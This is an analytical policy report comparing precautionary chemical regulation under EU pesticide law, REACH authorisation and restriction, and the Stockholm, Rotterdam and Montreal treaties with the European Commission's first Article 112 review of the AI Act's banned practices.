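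The political scientist David Vogel reached a different conclusion in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He studied risks that had become politically important and argued that Europe had become stricter than the United States since 1990. An average can hide such a change because it gives an obscure hazard the same weight as genetically modified food. This is a reasonable objection to averaging if the question is which risks matter most to the public. But people notice European strictness in prominent disputes, so a sample of those disputes may exaggerate it.

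Neither comparison isolates the effect of the principle. Vogel attributes Europe's shift to public pressure, political leaders' preferences and new rules for assessing risk, which included the principle. The shift also began around the time governments were negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, so the same concerns could have produced both. The random sample ends in 2004, before the EU adopted its present pesticide law, so it would miss any effect the principle had through that law.

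Research on how the EU applies the precautionary principle gives little reason to expect the principle to have a large independent effect. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 laws and court decisions and found no clear threshold of harm or uncertainty at which the principle applied. Legislators followed the Commission's guidance inconsistently, while judges were more consistent and required plausible evidence of a hazard.

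The EU is now stricter than the United States on pesticides. Nathan Donley of the Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, counted 72 pesticides in 2019 that American farmers could use outdoors but that the EU had banned or was phasing out. Yet much of this difference could come from how the two systems handle approvals. American manufacturers must also supply safety data, and when EPA reviewed older pesticides under a 1988 law, without a precautionary principle, about 37% of 613 groups of active ingredients lost their registration.

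The EU's review removed about 74% of its older substances, twice the American share. The two lists are not equivalent, because the European one included substances sold in only one small country, many of which were probably not worth defending. American law also weighs a pesticide's economic benefits against its risks more openly, and American registrations have no expiry date comparable to Europe's. EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years, but the product stays on sale until the manufacturer withdraws it or EPA completes a long legal process to cancel it. Donley found that most recent American cancellations were voluntary.

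## Permission to use hazardous chemicals under the European Union's REACH law

A pesticide needs the EU's approval before anyone can sell it, but most other chemicals do not. The EU's main law on these other chemicals is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), adopted in 2006. It cites the precautionary principle and requires firms to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Firms must supply safety data when they register a substance, but they can keep selling it without approval.

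The EU can act against a dangerous substance in two ways. Under authorisation, it sets a date after which nobody may use the substance without permission, so a firm that wants to keep using it must justify doing so. Under restriction, the substance stays legal until regulators show that the risk is unacceptable and ban or limit particular uses. Regulators have tried both approaches on some chemicals.

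### From the candidate list to a decision

Authorisation begins when a member state, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) at the Commission's request, proposes to identify a substance as "of very high concern". The qualifying hazards, such as causing cancer, are much the same as those that can bar a pesticide. After a 45-day consultation, the substance can join the candidate list, which had 235 entries by the end of 2023, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2023*. Suppliers must then give their customers safety information, but the substance remains legal.

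Every two years ECHA recommends substances for the authorisation list, giving priority to those that firms use in large volumes or in ways that spread them widely. The Commission and the member states decide, and they have no deadline for listing any particular candidate. Each listed substance gets a cut-off date, called the sunset date, and an application deadline 18 months earlier. Some uses are exempt, notably turning the substance into another chemical. More than 99% of the use of 1,2-dichloroethane, a listed solvent, is exempt because it goes into making PVC.

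An applicant must submit a safety report and an analysis of alternatives that covers their risks and whether they are technically and economically feasible. If suitable alternatives exist in general, the applicant must also submit a plan for switching. Two ECHA committees, one for risk and one for economics, give opinions, and the Commission decides together with the member states.

Alternatives do not always affect the decision. If a substance has a safe level of exposure and the firm keeps exposure below it, the Commission must grant permission even if a safer substance is available. If the substance has no safe level, or the firm cannot stay below it, the Commission may grant permission only if the benefits of continued use outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

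Permission lasts until a review date, when the firm has to apply again. ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) reports that applicants asked for 11.5 years on average and the committees recommended 8.8. The committees also recommended extra conditions, such as better ventilation, in about half of their opinions.

A firm that applies before the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, which greatly weakens the ban. In October 2022 the Commission had not decided an application from 2013 to use phthalates, which soften plastics. By then a separate restriction on four phthalates had been in effect for two years. The European Ombudsman criticised such delays in October 2024. The Commission replied that it was not being lenient to applicants and blamed a large rise in applications, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more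 transparent in its decisions*.

### Applications, refusals and substances nobody defended

| Measure | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Substances on the authorisation list | August 2022 | 59 |
| Listed substances for which nobody had applied | August 2022 | 25 |
| Applications | December 2020 | 213 |
| Separate uses in those applications | December 2020 | 340 |
| Commission decisions | December 2020 | 288 |

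ECHA counts a separate decision for each applicant and use, so three firms applying together for two uses can produce six decisions. The 288 decisions are therefore not comparable with the 213 applications.

There seems to be no official total of refusals or withdrawals. The European Commission publishes a list of applications and their status, including one that the company Plastic Planet withdrew in July 2023. CDX's *European Commission Updates REACH Authorisation Decisions List* (2026) notes that the list includes some refusals and withdrawals, and many permissions that are valid or have expired. The Commission can also grant part of a request, as it did in February 2026 for a firm that uses chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026). Refusals appear to be rare, but the refusal rate is unknown without a total.

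ECHA puts more weight on the substances for which nobody applied, which it called "a clear indication that substitution has taken place" in 2021. Its later figures make this doubtful. ECHA's *Changes in market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022) reports that only five of the 25 substances had been registered in 2010 and that 16 were not registered at all. Firms may have used some of them in small amounts, but in most cases there was probably little use to replace.

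Listing an unused substance can still be useful because it prevents future use. Nine of the 16 unregistered substances are phthalates, and a firm that loses one phthalate might otherwise turn to another. But these unused substances should not count as chemicals that authorisation drove off the market. The EU's review of older pesticides also removed many products that nobody defended, but those products had been on sale.

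When firms do apply, most of the evidence comes from them. Firms applying to use carcinogens and chemicals that harm reproduction estimated the benefits of continued use at €41.4 billion a year. ECHA's economics committee cut this to €8.7 billion. Many applicants had ignored the profits that competitors with safer products would gain if the Commission refused permission. Even the lower figure is about 17 times ECHA's estimate of the health damage, €0.5 billion a year. But ECHA warns that its committees did not conclusively establish the benefits, so this ratio is weak evidence that the permissions were worth granting.

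### Whether firms switched to safer chemicals

ECHA estimates that the EU market volume of the 34 listed substances for which firms have applied for permission, or are still expected to, fell by 45% between 2010 and 2021. Coal tar pitch makes up most of the tonnage, and its volume fell much less than that of the rest. Sales of five phthalates fell by 91% and sales of trichloroethylene by about 95%, while sales of the solvent diglyme rose by about 10%. The figures exclude exempt uses, and ECHA had to fill many gaps in the data because firms do not have to report their volumes every year.

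The timing of the declines also varied. Use of the phthalates had already fallen by about 84% before their cut-off date in 2015, perhaps because firms prepared early or customers already wanted alternatives. Trichloroethylene use hardly changed before its cut-off date, then fell by an average of 19% of its starting volume a year. That pattern is easier to attribute to authorisation. But ECHA could not demonstrate a causal effect for the EU as a whole because it had no comparable data on substances outside the authorisation list.

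A study of Sweden found that five years after the EU added substances to the authorisation list, firms had cut their annual use of them by about 40% relative to other substances of very high concern. The comparison substances were also of very high concern, so the estimate probably leaves out any effect of the candidate list. The study covers only one country, and the results did not hold for every chemical. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* found sizeable effects in two case studies, but similar analyses of a group of industrial detergents did not give robust results.

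Surveys provide weaker evidence. For *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), ECHA asked industry associations and more than 80 companies why they replaced hazardous chemicals. Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA survey identifies drivers and barriers of chemical substitution* reports that 19% of the companies did so after a restriction and 15% after the EU put a substance on the candidate or authorisation list. Another 13% cited customers' demands, and 13% cited their own sustainability policies. Companies that had replaced a chemical were probably more likely to answer, since doing so would make them look good to their regulator. The sample is also too small for the difference between 19% and 15% to mean much.

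ECHA also surveyed applicants about the cost of applying. It received 84 replies, a response rate of 40%, and estimated an average cost of nearly €200,000 per use. That cost gives firms a reason to look for a substitute or give up a marginal product. But the survey covered only firms that applied, so it can't measure how many others the cost deterred.

A substitute may also be hazardous. The main alternative to trichloroethylene is perchloroethylene, which the US EPA also restricted in 2024. ECHA lacked the data to tell whether European firms had started using more of it. As use of the five phthalates fell by more than 200,000 tonnes, use of three common replacements rose by about 70,000 tonnes. ECHA has since concluded that two of the three also need an EU-wide restriction.

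### The lead chromate case

Lead chromates are yellow and red pigments used in road markings, metal paints and plastics. Lead can damage children's brains, and the chromium in these pigments can cause lung tumours. A Canadian company applied to keep selling them after the 2015 cut-off date, and the Commission gave permission in September 2016.

Sweden sued, pointing out that it had not used such paints for 30 years (ClientEarth 2021), which suggested that alternatives were available. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission because the Commission had not properly examined whether they were. The Commission had told buyers to use the pigments only where no alternative performed well enough, which left buyers to decide something the Commission should have settled itself.

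A technical officer at the Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the ruling because it rewarded companies that were already developing safer products (Swedish Chemicals Agency, *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden*, 2019). The Commission appealed, but in February 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the Commission had failed to verify that the various uses had no alternatives (VATupdate, 2021). The judges still left the permission in effect until the Commission made a new decision.

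The Commission refused permission for the remaining uses in 2022, and sales in the EU ended that year. It had less freedom than an American agency that loses a case under NEPA, because under REACH it cannot permit these pigments if a suitable alternative exists.

But the ruling did little to end sales sooner. Permission for some uses, including road markings, had run out by 2019, and permission for the rest was due to expire in 2022. The company sold the pigments for about seven years after the cut-off date and about three years after a court first annulled its permission. Sweden's victory probably did more to prevent a renewal than to stop existing sales.

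### The chromium trioxide case

Chromium trioxide is a carcinogen that metalworking firms use to coat parts and protect them from corrosion. In 2020 the Commission gave several suppliers permission to sell it for broad categories of use. A permission also covers the suppliers' customers, and some applications for permission to use chromium covered thousands of workplaces. Alternatives are hard to assess across such a broad range of uses, since a coating that works for a bathroom fitting may fail on an aircraft.

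The European Parliament challenged the permission, and on 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled it for three uses and for mixing the products needed for them. The Commission had relied on an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023). The court delayed the annulment for up to a year because an immediate annulment would have left these uses unregulated. The likely reason for this gap is that annulling a permission makes the application pending again, and a firm with a pending application can continue without the permission's conditions. The delay ended on 20 April 2024, according to the European Commission's guidance, *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025).

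Many firms sought their own permission instead of giving up chromium. ECHA received 100 applications and renewal requests in 2023, an increase it attributed mainly to chromium(VI), the group of chemicals that includes chromium trioxide. Some of these firms would have applied anyway as their older permissions neared expiry. The Commission granted more permissions in late 2025 and early 2026, and extended many existing chromium permissions to 1 July 2030, according to CDX.

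Chromium trioxide use fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2021, to roughly 8,000 tonnes a year, but this was before the ruling. Its continued use since then suggests that the court changed how firms obtained permission more than whether they obtained it. The outcome probably differed from that for lead chromates because more users of chromium trioxide had no easy substitute. One importer had applied to sell the lead chromate pigments, and one country had managed without paints containing them for decades.

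### From individual permissions to a chromium restriction

In 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium(VI) because it no longer thought authorisation was the best way to control the risks. The proposed restriction would let firms continue using the chemicals if they kept emissions and workers' exposure below set limits. About three years later, ECHA sent the Commission its committees' final opinion (Szombathy 2026, *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal*).

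The risk committee wanted stricter conditions than originally proposed, because it had too little evidence that any level of exposure was safe. The economics committee backed the stricter of two sets of limits but thought that going further would probably cost too much. If the Commission adopts the restriction and removes these chemicals from the authorisation list, firms will no longer have to show that they have no alternative. This would put less pressure on firms that could switch, but it might better protect workers at plants that have waited years for a decision.

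A restriction also takes less work per firm, since a single rule applies to everyone. ECHA reports that its economics committee had issued nearly 400 opinions on applications for permission and 41 on proposed restrictions by the end of 2022. But regulators have to assemble the evidence for a restriction themselves, and the substance stays on sale while they do.

The process can move fairly quickly for a single chemical. France proposed restricting octocrylene, a sunscreen ingredient that is very toxic to aquatic life, in July 2025. ECHA had sent its committees' opinions to the Commission by early November 2026, about 16 months later (Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oktokrilen* (2026)). The Commission may now propose a rule, which must go through a committee of member states and be scrutinized by the European Parliament and the Council before it becomes law.

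### The PFAS proposal

PFAS are much harder to restrict. The proposal covers some 10,000 compounds (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), because regulating them one at a time would take too long and let manufacturers keep switching to unregulated ones. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) finds that manufacturers often did switch after earlier restrictions, which took five years on average.

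Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark announced their plan to restrict PFAS as a group in 2020, registered it in July 2021 and submitted the full proposal in 2023. ECHA backed a wide-ranging restriction in March 2026. Pacheco (2026) reported that month that the Commission would decide by the end of the year whether to act. ECHA's economics committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) now predicts legislation in early 2027.

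| Process | Began | Position in early December 2026 | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFAS restriction | July 2021 | Committees have finished, Commission has yet to decide | Nearly five and a half years |
| Chromium(VI) restriction | 2023 | Committees have finished, Commission has yet to decide | About three years |
| Revision of REACH | October 2020 | No revised law in force | About six years |

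The auditors attribute the slow progress on PFAS to the breadth and complexity of the proposal. They also found that REACH had not produced enough data to assess the dangers of most PFAS, although in principle a firm cannot sell a chemical without supplying data on it. The missing data help manufacturers under restriction, because regulators have to show the risk, whereas under authorisation a firm that could not supply them would have trouble getting permission.

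The PFAS proposal may also have displaced smaller ones. The EU has begun no other PFAS restrictions since then, according to the European Court of Auditors, and some member states have adopted stricter rules without waiting for the EU. A narrower proposal might have ended some uses years ago, but firms could then have replaced the banned PFAS with others.

Many other planned restrictions have stalled. In 2022 the Commission published a plan to restrict groups of chemicals, including flame retardants, bisphenols and PVC, but nothing in the plan would ban them automatically if the Commission fell behind. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, and the European Environmental Bureau found that nearly two-thirds of the plan's 22 items had effectively stalled. Both groups campaign for faster action and might judge progress harshly.

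The Commission promised to revise REACH in its chemicals strategy of October 2020 and originally planned to propose the revision in 2022. In November 2026 the auditors were still asking the Commission to shorten the procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029.

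## Review committees in the chemical treaties

Governments also restrict chemicals through treaties, three of which oblige them to keep considering new restrictions. Under the Stockholm Convention, they have acted on every chemical their experts recommended restricting. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a few governments have spent 20 years blocking a duty to warn importers about asbestos. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and decided less than three years later to phase them out.

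### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, covers toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where they are used. It initially covered 12 chemicals, including the insecticide DDT. The convention has 186 member governments, known as parties.

Any party may nominate another chemical, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*. A committee of 31 experts first screens it for persistence, build-up in living things, long-range travel and harm. If it passes, the committee writes a risk profile assessing whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough damage to justify global action. The committee then evaluates possible controls, including their costs and the alternatives, and recommends whether governments should eliminate or restrict the chemical and which uses to exempt. The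 conference of the parties, which normally meets every two years, may accept or reject the recommendation.

Governments have so far never rejected a recommendation from the committee to list a chemical. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), from a service that reports on environmental talks, they have listed all 22 chemicals the committee recommended. The report names 25, however, so its total probably leaves out the three that governments added in May 2025. Those 25 and the original 12 make 37 listed chemicals or groups of chemicals.

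Three more nominations bring the total to 28. One is a group of brominated dioxins and furans, by-products of burning waste, which has reached the risk profile stage. The other two are flame retardants, which the committee was due to screen in September 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*).

This record partly reflects which chemicals governments choose to nominate, since they have little reason to prepare a case that is likely to fail.

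| Chemical | Passed screening | Governments listed it | Exempted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in plastics | 2006 | 2017 | Several |
| Methoxychlor, an insecticide | 2019 | 2023 | None |
| UV-328, a plastics additive | 2021 | 2023 | Several, with aircraft uses added in 2025 |
| Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide | 2022 | 2025 | Certain crops and pests, cattle ticks, building foundations |
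| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in PVC | 2022 | 2025 | More than a dozen, some until 2041 |
| Long-chain PFCAs, a type of PFAS | 2022 | 2025 | Some semiconductors and vehicle parts |

Recent reviews have taken between two and four years, which is quick compared with the EU's PFAS restriction. But a few experts can delay one. In 2025 members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence on brominated dioxins unconvincing, while other members cited the treaty's version of the precautionary principle. The committee could have voted, as it did at all three stages for the insecticide endosulfan, but it deferred its decision for a year. As a result, the 2027 conference will be the first since 2009 with no new chemicals to consider, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the Bulletin.

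### Exemptions from the Stockholm bans

Governments often weaken a listing at the conference itself. For chlorpyrifos and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2025, they asked for many exemptions that the committee had not reviewed or had thought unnecessary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) quotes a delegate who said the requests made the committee's work "seem irrelevant". The EU asked other parties to stop making such requests, although it had itself sought exemptions for military uses.

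UV-328 shows how a review can go wrong when it depends on industry for information. Airlines' representatives had told the committee that the industry was already replacing the chemical in aircraft tapes and adhesives. After governments agreed to ban it in 2023, it was found in nearly 4,000 planes on order for more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only eight or nine grams, but accepting delivery could have broken the treaty. In 2025 governments reopened a listing for the first time in the treaty's history, allowed these uses until the end of 2030, and urged one another not to reopen listings again.

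Exemptions normally expire after five years, so a government that wants to keep one has to ask for more time. This default favours a ban, but the conference can grant extensions. In 2025 it agreed to South Korea's request to extend the exemption for firefighting foam containing the PFAS chemical PFOA by four years.

### The vote on pentachlorophenol

If the parties can't reach consensus on a Stockholm listing, three-quarters of those voting can adopt it. They first did so in 2015, for pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. India had taken part in the committee's review but rejected its findings at the conference. Switzerland called for a vote, and 94 countries voted for the ban, two voted against it, and eight abstained (EnviroNews Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally*). The listing still allowed the chemical in utility poles and their crossarms (PAN International's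 *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties*).

The vote stopped India from blocking a ban on pentachlorophenol for other parties, but it did not oblige India to stop using the chemical. A new listing binds most parties automatically after a set period, but some can opt out, and others, including India, are bound only if they opt in.

The possibility of a vote may also discourage governments from blocking a listing. In April 2025 Russia opposed listing long-chain PFCAs and called for more research, but the conference listed them (Earth Negotiations Bulletin 2025). Russia could expect to lose a vote, so it had little to gain by continuing to object, although its private reasons are unknown.

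### Why the Rotterdam Convention lists fewer chemicals

A Rotterdam listing lets each importing country decide whether to accept a chemical, rather than banning it. Exporters must tell importing countries about the chemical's dangers, and exporting countries must respect the importing countries' decisions. The treaty has 167 parties and covers 56 chemicals.

Once countries in two regions have reported that they banned or severely restricted a chemical, a review committee checks whether their notifications meet the treaty's criteria. If they do, the committee recommends listing the chemical. The conference can list it only by consensus, so a single objection blocks the listing.

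| Conference | Stockholm: listed / recommended | Rotterdam: listed / recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

The Rotterdam column counts a blocked chemical again at each conference. Governments listed five of the 13 distinct chemicals (38%), which is still far below the Stockholm rate.

Governments fight harder over a Rotterdam listing, which is a warning, than over a ban. Many parties say that a listing exposes a pesticide to further restrictions. The UN's food agency treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate international framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina and others add that private certifiers treat a listing as a ban, which could shut their farmers out of export markets. Observers doubted this, because certifiers had blacklisted many of the pesticides before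 any listing.

The Bulletin's analysis attributes the remaining deadlocks almost entirely to countries that produce the chemicals. This explanation fits asbestos better than pesticides. Guatemala, Ecuador and Paraguay were among the countries that opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat, and they probably care more about using it on crops than about making it.

Governments can also drop their objections. Fenthion is a pesticide that African countries use against crop-eating birds. In 2015 governments agreed that certain concentrated forms of it met the criteria for listing, but a few blocked the listing because they had no good alternative. In 2025 everyone supported it. Fenthion was still in production and use, so one experienced observer wondered whether advice on other ways to control the birds had changed their minds.

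### Twenty years of chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind of asbestos still widely traded. Governments listed four other kinds before the treaty's first conference in 2004, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011). They probably left chrysotile out because trade in it was worth so much, an estimated $600 million a year in 2005.

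The Rotterdam Convention's review committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos in February 2005, and governments agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. But they have failed to list it at ten conferences, the tenth in 2025. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* covers the first nine.

Insurance Journal (2011) lists the objectors for 2011, The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists those for 2013, and Larson's *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (2015) lists those for 2015. *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*, by the global union federation IndustriALL, lists those for 2017, and *UN Convention Defiled*, by the campaigner Kazan-Allen, lists those for 2023. The lists may be incomplete.

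| Conference | Countries named as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
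| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

The objectors gave both scientific and economic reasons. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. The World Health Organization classes chrysotile as a carcinogen. India, Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe asked to wait for new evidence. The EU and 33 countries spoke in favour of listing. One of those countries was Iran, which had objected in 2006.

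The economic reasons seem to matter more. Russia and Kazakhstan are among the largest producers, and India is the largest buyer. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, soon after its last mines stopped operating, although the evidence on cancer had hardly changed. Belarus objected at the same conference that welcomed it as a new party.

Supporters of listing have tried to get around the veto. In 2017 they proposed allowing listing by a three-quarters vote, but the objectors blocked this, according to Hazards, a campaigning magazine. In 2023 other governments proposed a separate list for blocked chemicals, which would have applied only to countries that ratified it. The treaty allows such amendments to be put to a vote, but the proposal fell just short of the three-quarters it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed a rule with the opposite aim, which would have allowed items to be dropped from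 the agenda after three conferences without agreement, but withdrew it.

Any country can ban chrysotile on its own, and dozens have, including the United States, which is not a party to the treaty. The failure to list chrysotile matters most to countries with few experts of their own, for which the treaty was designed. Some unions also suspect that the asbestos industry cites this failure as a sign that people can use chrysotile safely. The next conference is due to reconsider the listing in Panama City, tentatively in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025)).

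### How the Montreal Protocol's cuts became phase-outs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with modest limits. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and use of five CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and then halve both by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to a freeze on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

The treaty requires governments to reassess these controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. This is only a duty to consider, but under the original treaty the 50% cut would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it. If governments can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can also deepen the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without further ratification.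 Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In London in 1990, governments agreed that industrial countries would end their production and use of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

New science best explains the timing. Two weeks after governments signed the treaty, researchers who had flown instruments over Antarctica reported strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. In May 1989, a year before the London meeting, more than 80 countries promised to give up CFCs by 2000. The duty to reassess therefore did not make governments want to ban CFCs, but it gave them a date and a quick procedure for turning their promise into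 law. They used the procedure again in 1992.

Substitutes made the decision much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them, whereas the owner of an asbestos mine can't expect to sell the replacements for asbestos. Governments moved more slowly where substitutes were poor. Industrial countries were due to give up most uses of methyl bromide, a fumigant, by 2005, but exemptions for some farmers continued for more than a decade, and the treaty still permits it for quarantine. Some substitutes also caused new problems. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

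Trade measures probably did more to bring countries into the Montreal Protocol than to tighten it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later had to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. A fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs, which gave them another reason to join. But most of the large producers had signed in 1987, before any of these measures took effect, so they can't explain why those countries later chose a full phase-out.

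### One pesticide under two treaties

The clearest evidence that the voting rule matters comes from chlorpyrifos. On 4 May 2025, governments agreed to ban it under the Stockholm Convention, with exemptions. Four days later, at the same joint meeting in Geneva, mostly the same governments failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, although listing would only have required exporters to inform importers. Russia's opposition was enough to block the listing because the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to list a chemical.

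Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule. A government that dislikes a Stockholm listing can seek an exemption or decline to be bound, while a Rotterdam listing applies to every party and has no exemptions. Governments therefore have less reason to block a listing under the Stockholm Convention, whatever the voting rule. Some governments also argued that a Rotterdam listing was unnecessary for chemicals that other treaties already control, including mercury and methyl bromide.

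The treaties also review different kinds of chemicals. Stockholm's committee considers only chemicals that persist in the environment and travel long distances, and industry had largely abandoned most of the original 12. A chemical can reach Rotterdam's committee after only two countries ban it, while many others still depend on it. The Montreal Protocol first covered a small family of gases made by a few large companies. If Rotterdam allowed a three-quarters vote, chrysotile would very likely be on its list, since only six countries opposed listing it in 2025. But a listing is only a warning to importers, and a vote to ban chrysotile worldwide might face many more objections.

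## The European Union's yearly review of banned AI practices

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of AI practices and, like the chemical treaties, requires an authority to keep considering whether to add to the list. The European Commission adopted its first review in May 2026, and a new ban took effect that December. The dates suggest that the review had little to do with the new ban, although the sequence looks like a duty to consider leading to a ban.

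### What Article 112(1) requires

The list of banned practices in Article 5 of the Act includes manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and reading employees' emotions at work. A second list, in Annex III, covers "high-risk" uses that stay legal under stricter rules, such as screening job applicants with software.

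The Commission must assess once a year whether either list needs amending and submit its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The European Commission's *Article 112* also requires it to take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and the AI Board, in which member states are represented. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. No finding obliges it to propose a ban, and a practice stays legal if the review is late.

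The duty is weaker for bans than for high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Only new legislation can change the list of bans in Article 5, so the Commission would need a majority in Parliament and enough governments in the Council to add one.

The duty could also lapse, because it lasts only as long as the Commission's power to amend Annex III. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

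### How the Commission carried out the first review

The first review was due in August 2025. That June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed it until the autumn because rules on general-purpose AI, which took effect in August, were more urgent. The Commission adopted the review on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. The American EPA had likewise neglected hazardous waste deadlines that had no automatic consequences.

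The Act sets out criteria for adding high-risk uses but none for adding bans, so the European Commission inferred its own from the law's purpose. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) requires both that a practice undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and that other EU laws leave a gap. The Commission also looked for "substantial evidence" that the current bans were inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a ban, whereas under EU pesticide law the manufacturer has to prove safety.

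The Commission first asked the member states whether to change the list of bans. At a meeting in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to, and nine governments also said so in writing. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February and that enforcement would not begin until August 2026, so there was little experience to draw on. That is a good reason to wait before judging how well the existing bans work, but a weaker reason not to add new ones, because enforcing the current list produces little evidence about practices outside it.

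The Commission then consulted the public from 6 June to 18 July 2025, mainly about the high-risk rules. It received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or roughly 55 to 60, proposed further bans. But the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so the other 90% did not necessarily oppose new bans.

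Finally, the Commission examined all 3,791 incidents recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Commission gave only rough shares, so the numbers below are calculated from those.

| How the Commission classified the incident | Approximate share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered by other EU laws | Almost half | 1,800–1,900 |
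| Covered by the Act's rules for products such as medical devices | 10% | 380 |
| Covered by the Act's transparency rules, or hypothetical | The remainder, just over 10% | 400–500 |
| Related to the banned practices, or possibly harmful enough to ban | 20% | 760 |
| Related to the high-risk uses | 10% | 380 |

The database collects its incidents automatically, mostly from press reports, and many happened outside Europe. The Commission warns that the entries are incomplete and often too short to classify properly. The sample also ended almost a year before the Commission adopted its report, so it misses the most recent incidents in a fast-changing field.

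The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents, those describing a risk that had not yet caused harm. This makes sense for a study of past damage, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to ban practices with rare but very severe dangers, because the evidence may arrive only with the first disaster. The precautionary principle exists partly to avoid waiting for such evidence.

### One gap and many postponed questions

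The Commission found one potential gap in the bans, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It checked the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, but they did not apply because a system that fakes a nude photograph does not manipulate the person shown into doing anything.

The Commission said it would analyse this gap further, but it did not propose a ban in the report. In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) takes the report's main finding to be that the lists need no amendments yet.

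The Commission postponed most of the other ideas it took seriously:

- Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in settings such as migration control, where it is legal but high-risk. The Commission saw no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people.
- Others raised addictive design and interfaces that trick users. The Commission thought existing bans and consumer law covered the worst cases.
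- AI used for scams may already be illegal under the ban on manipulation if it causes significant financial harm. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant".
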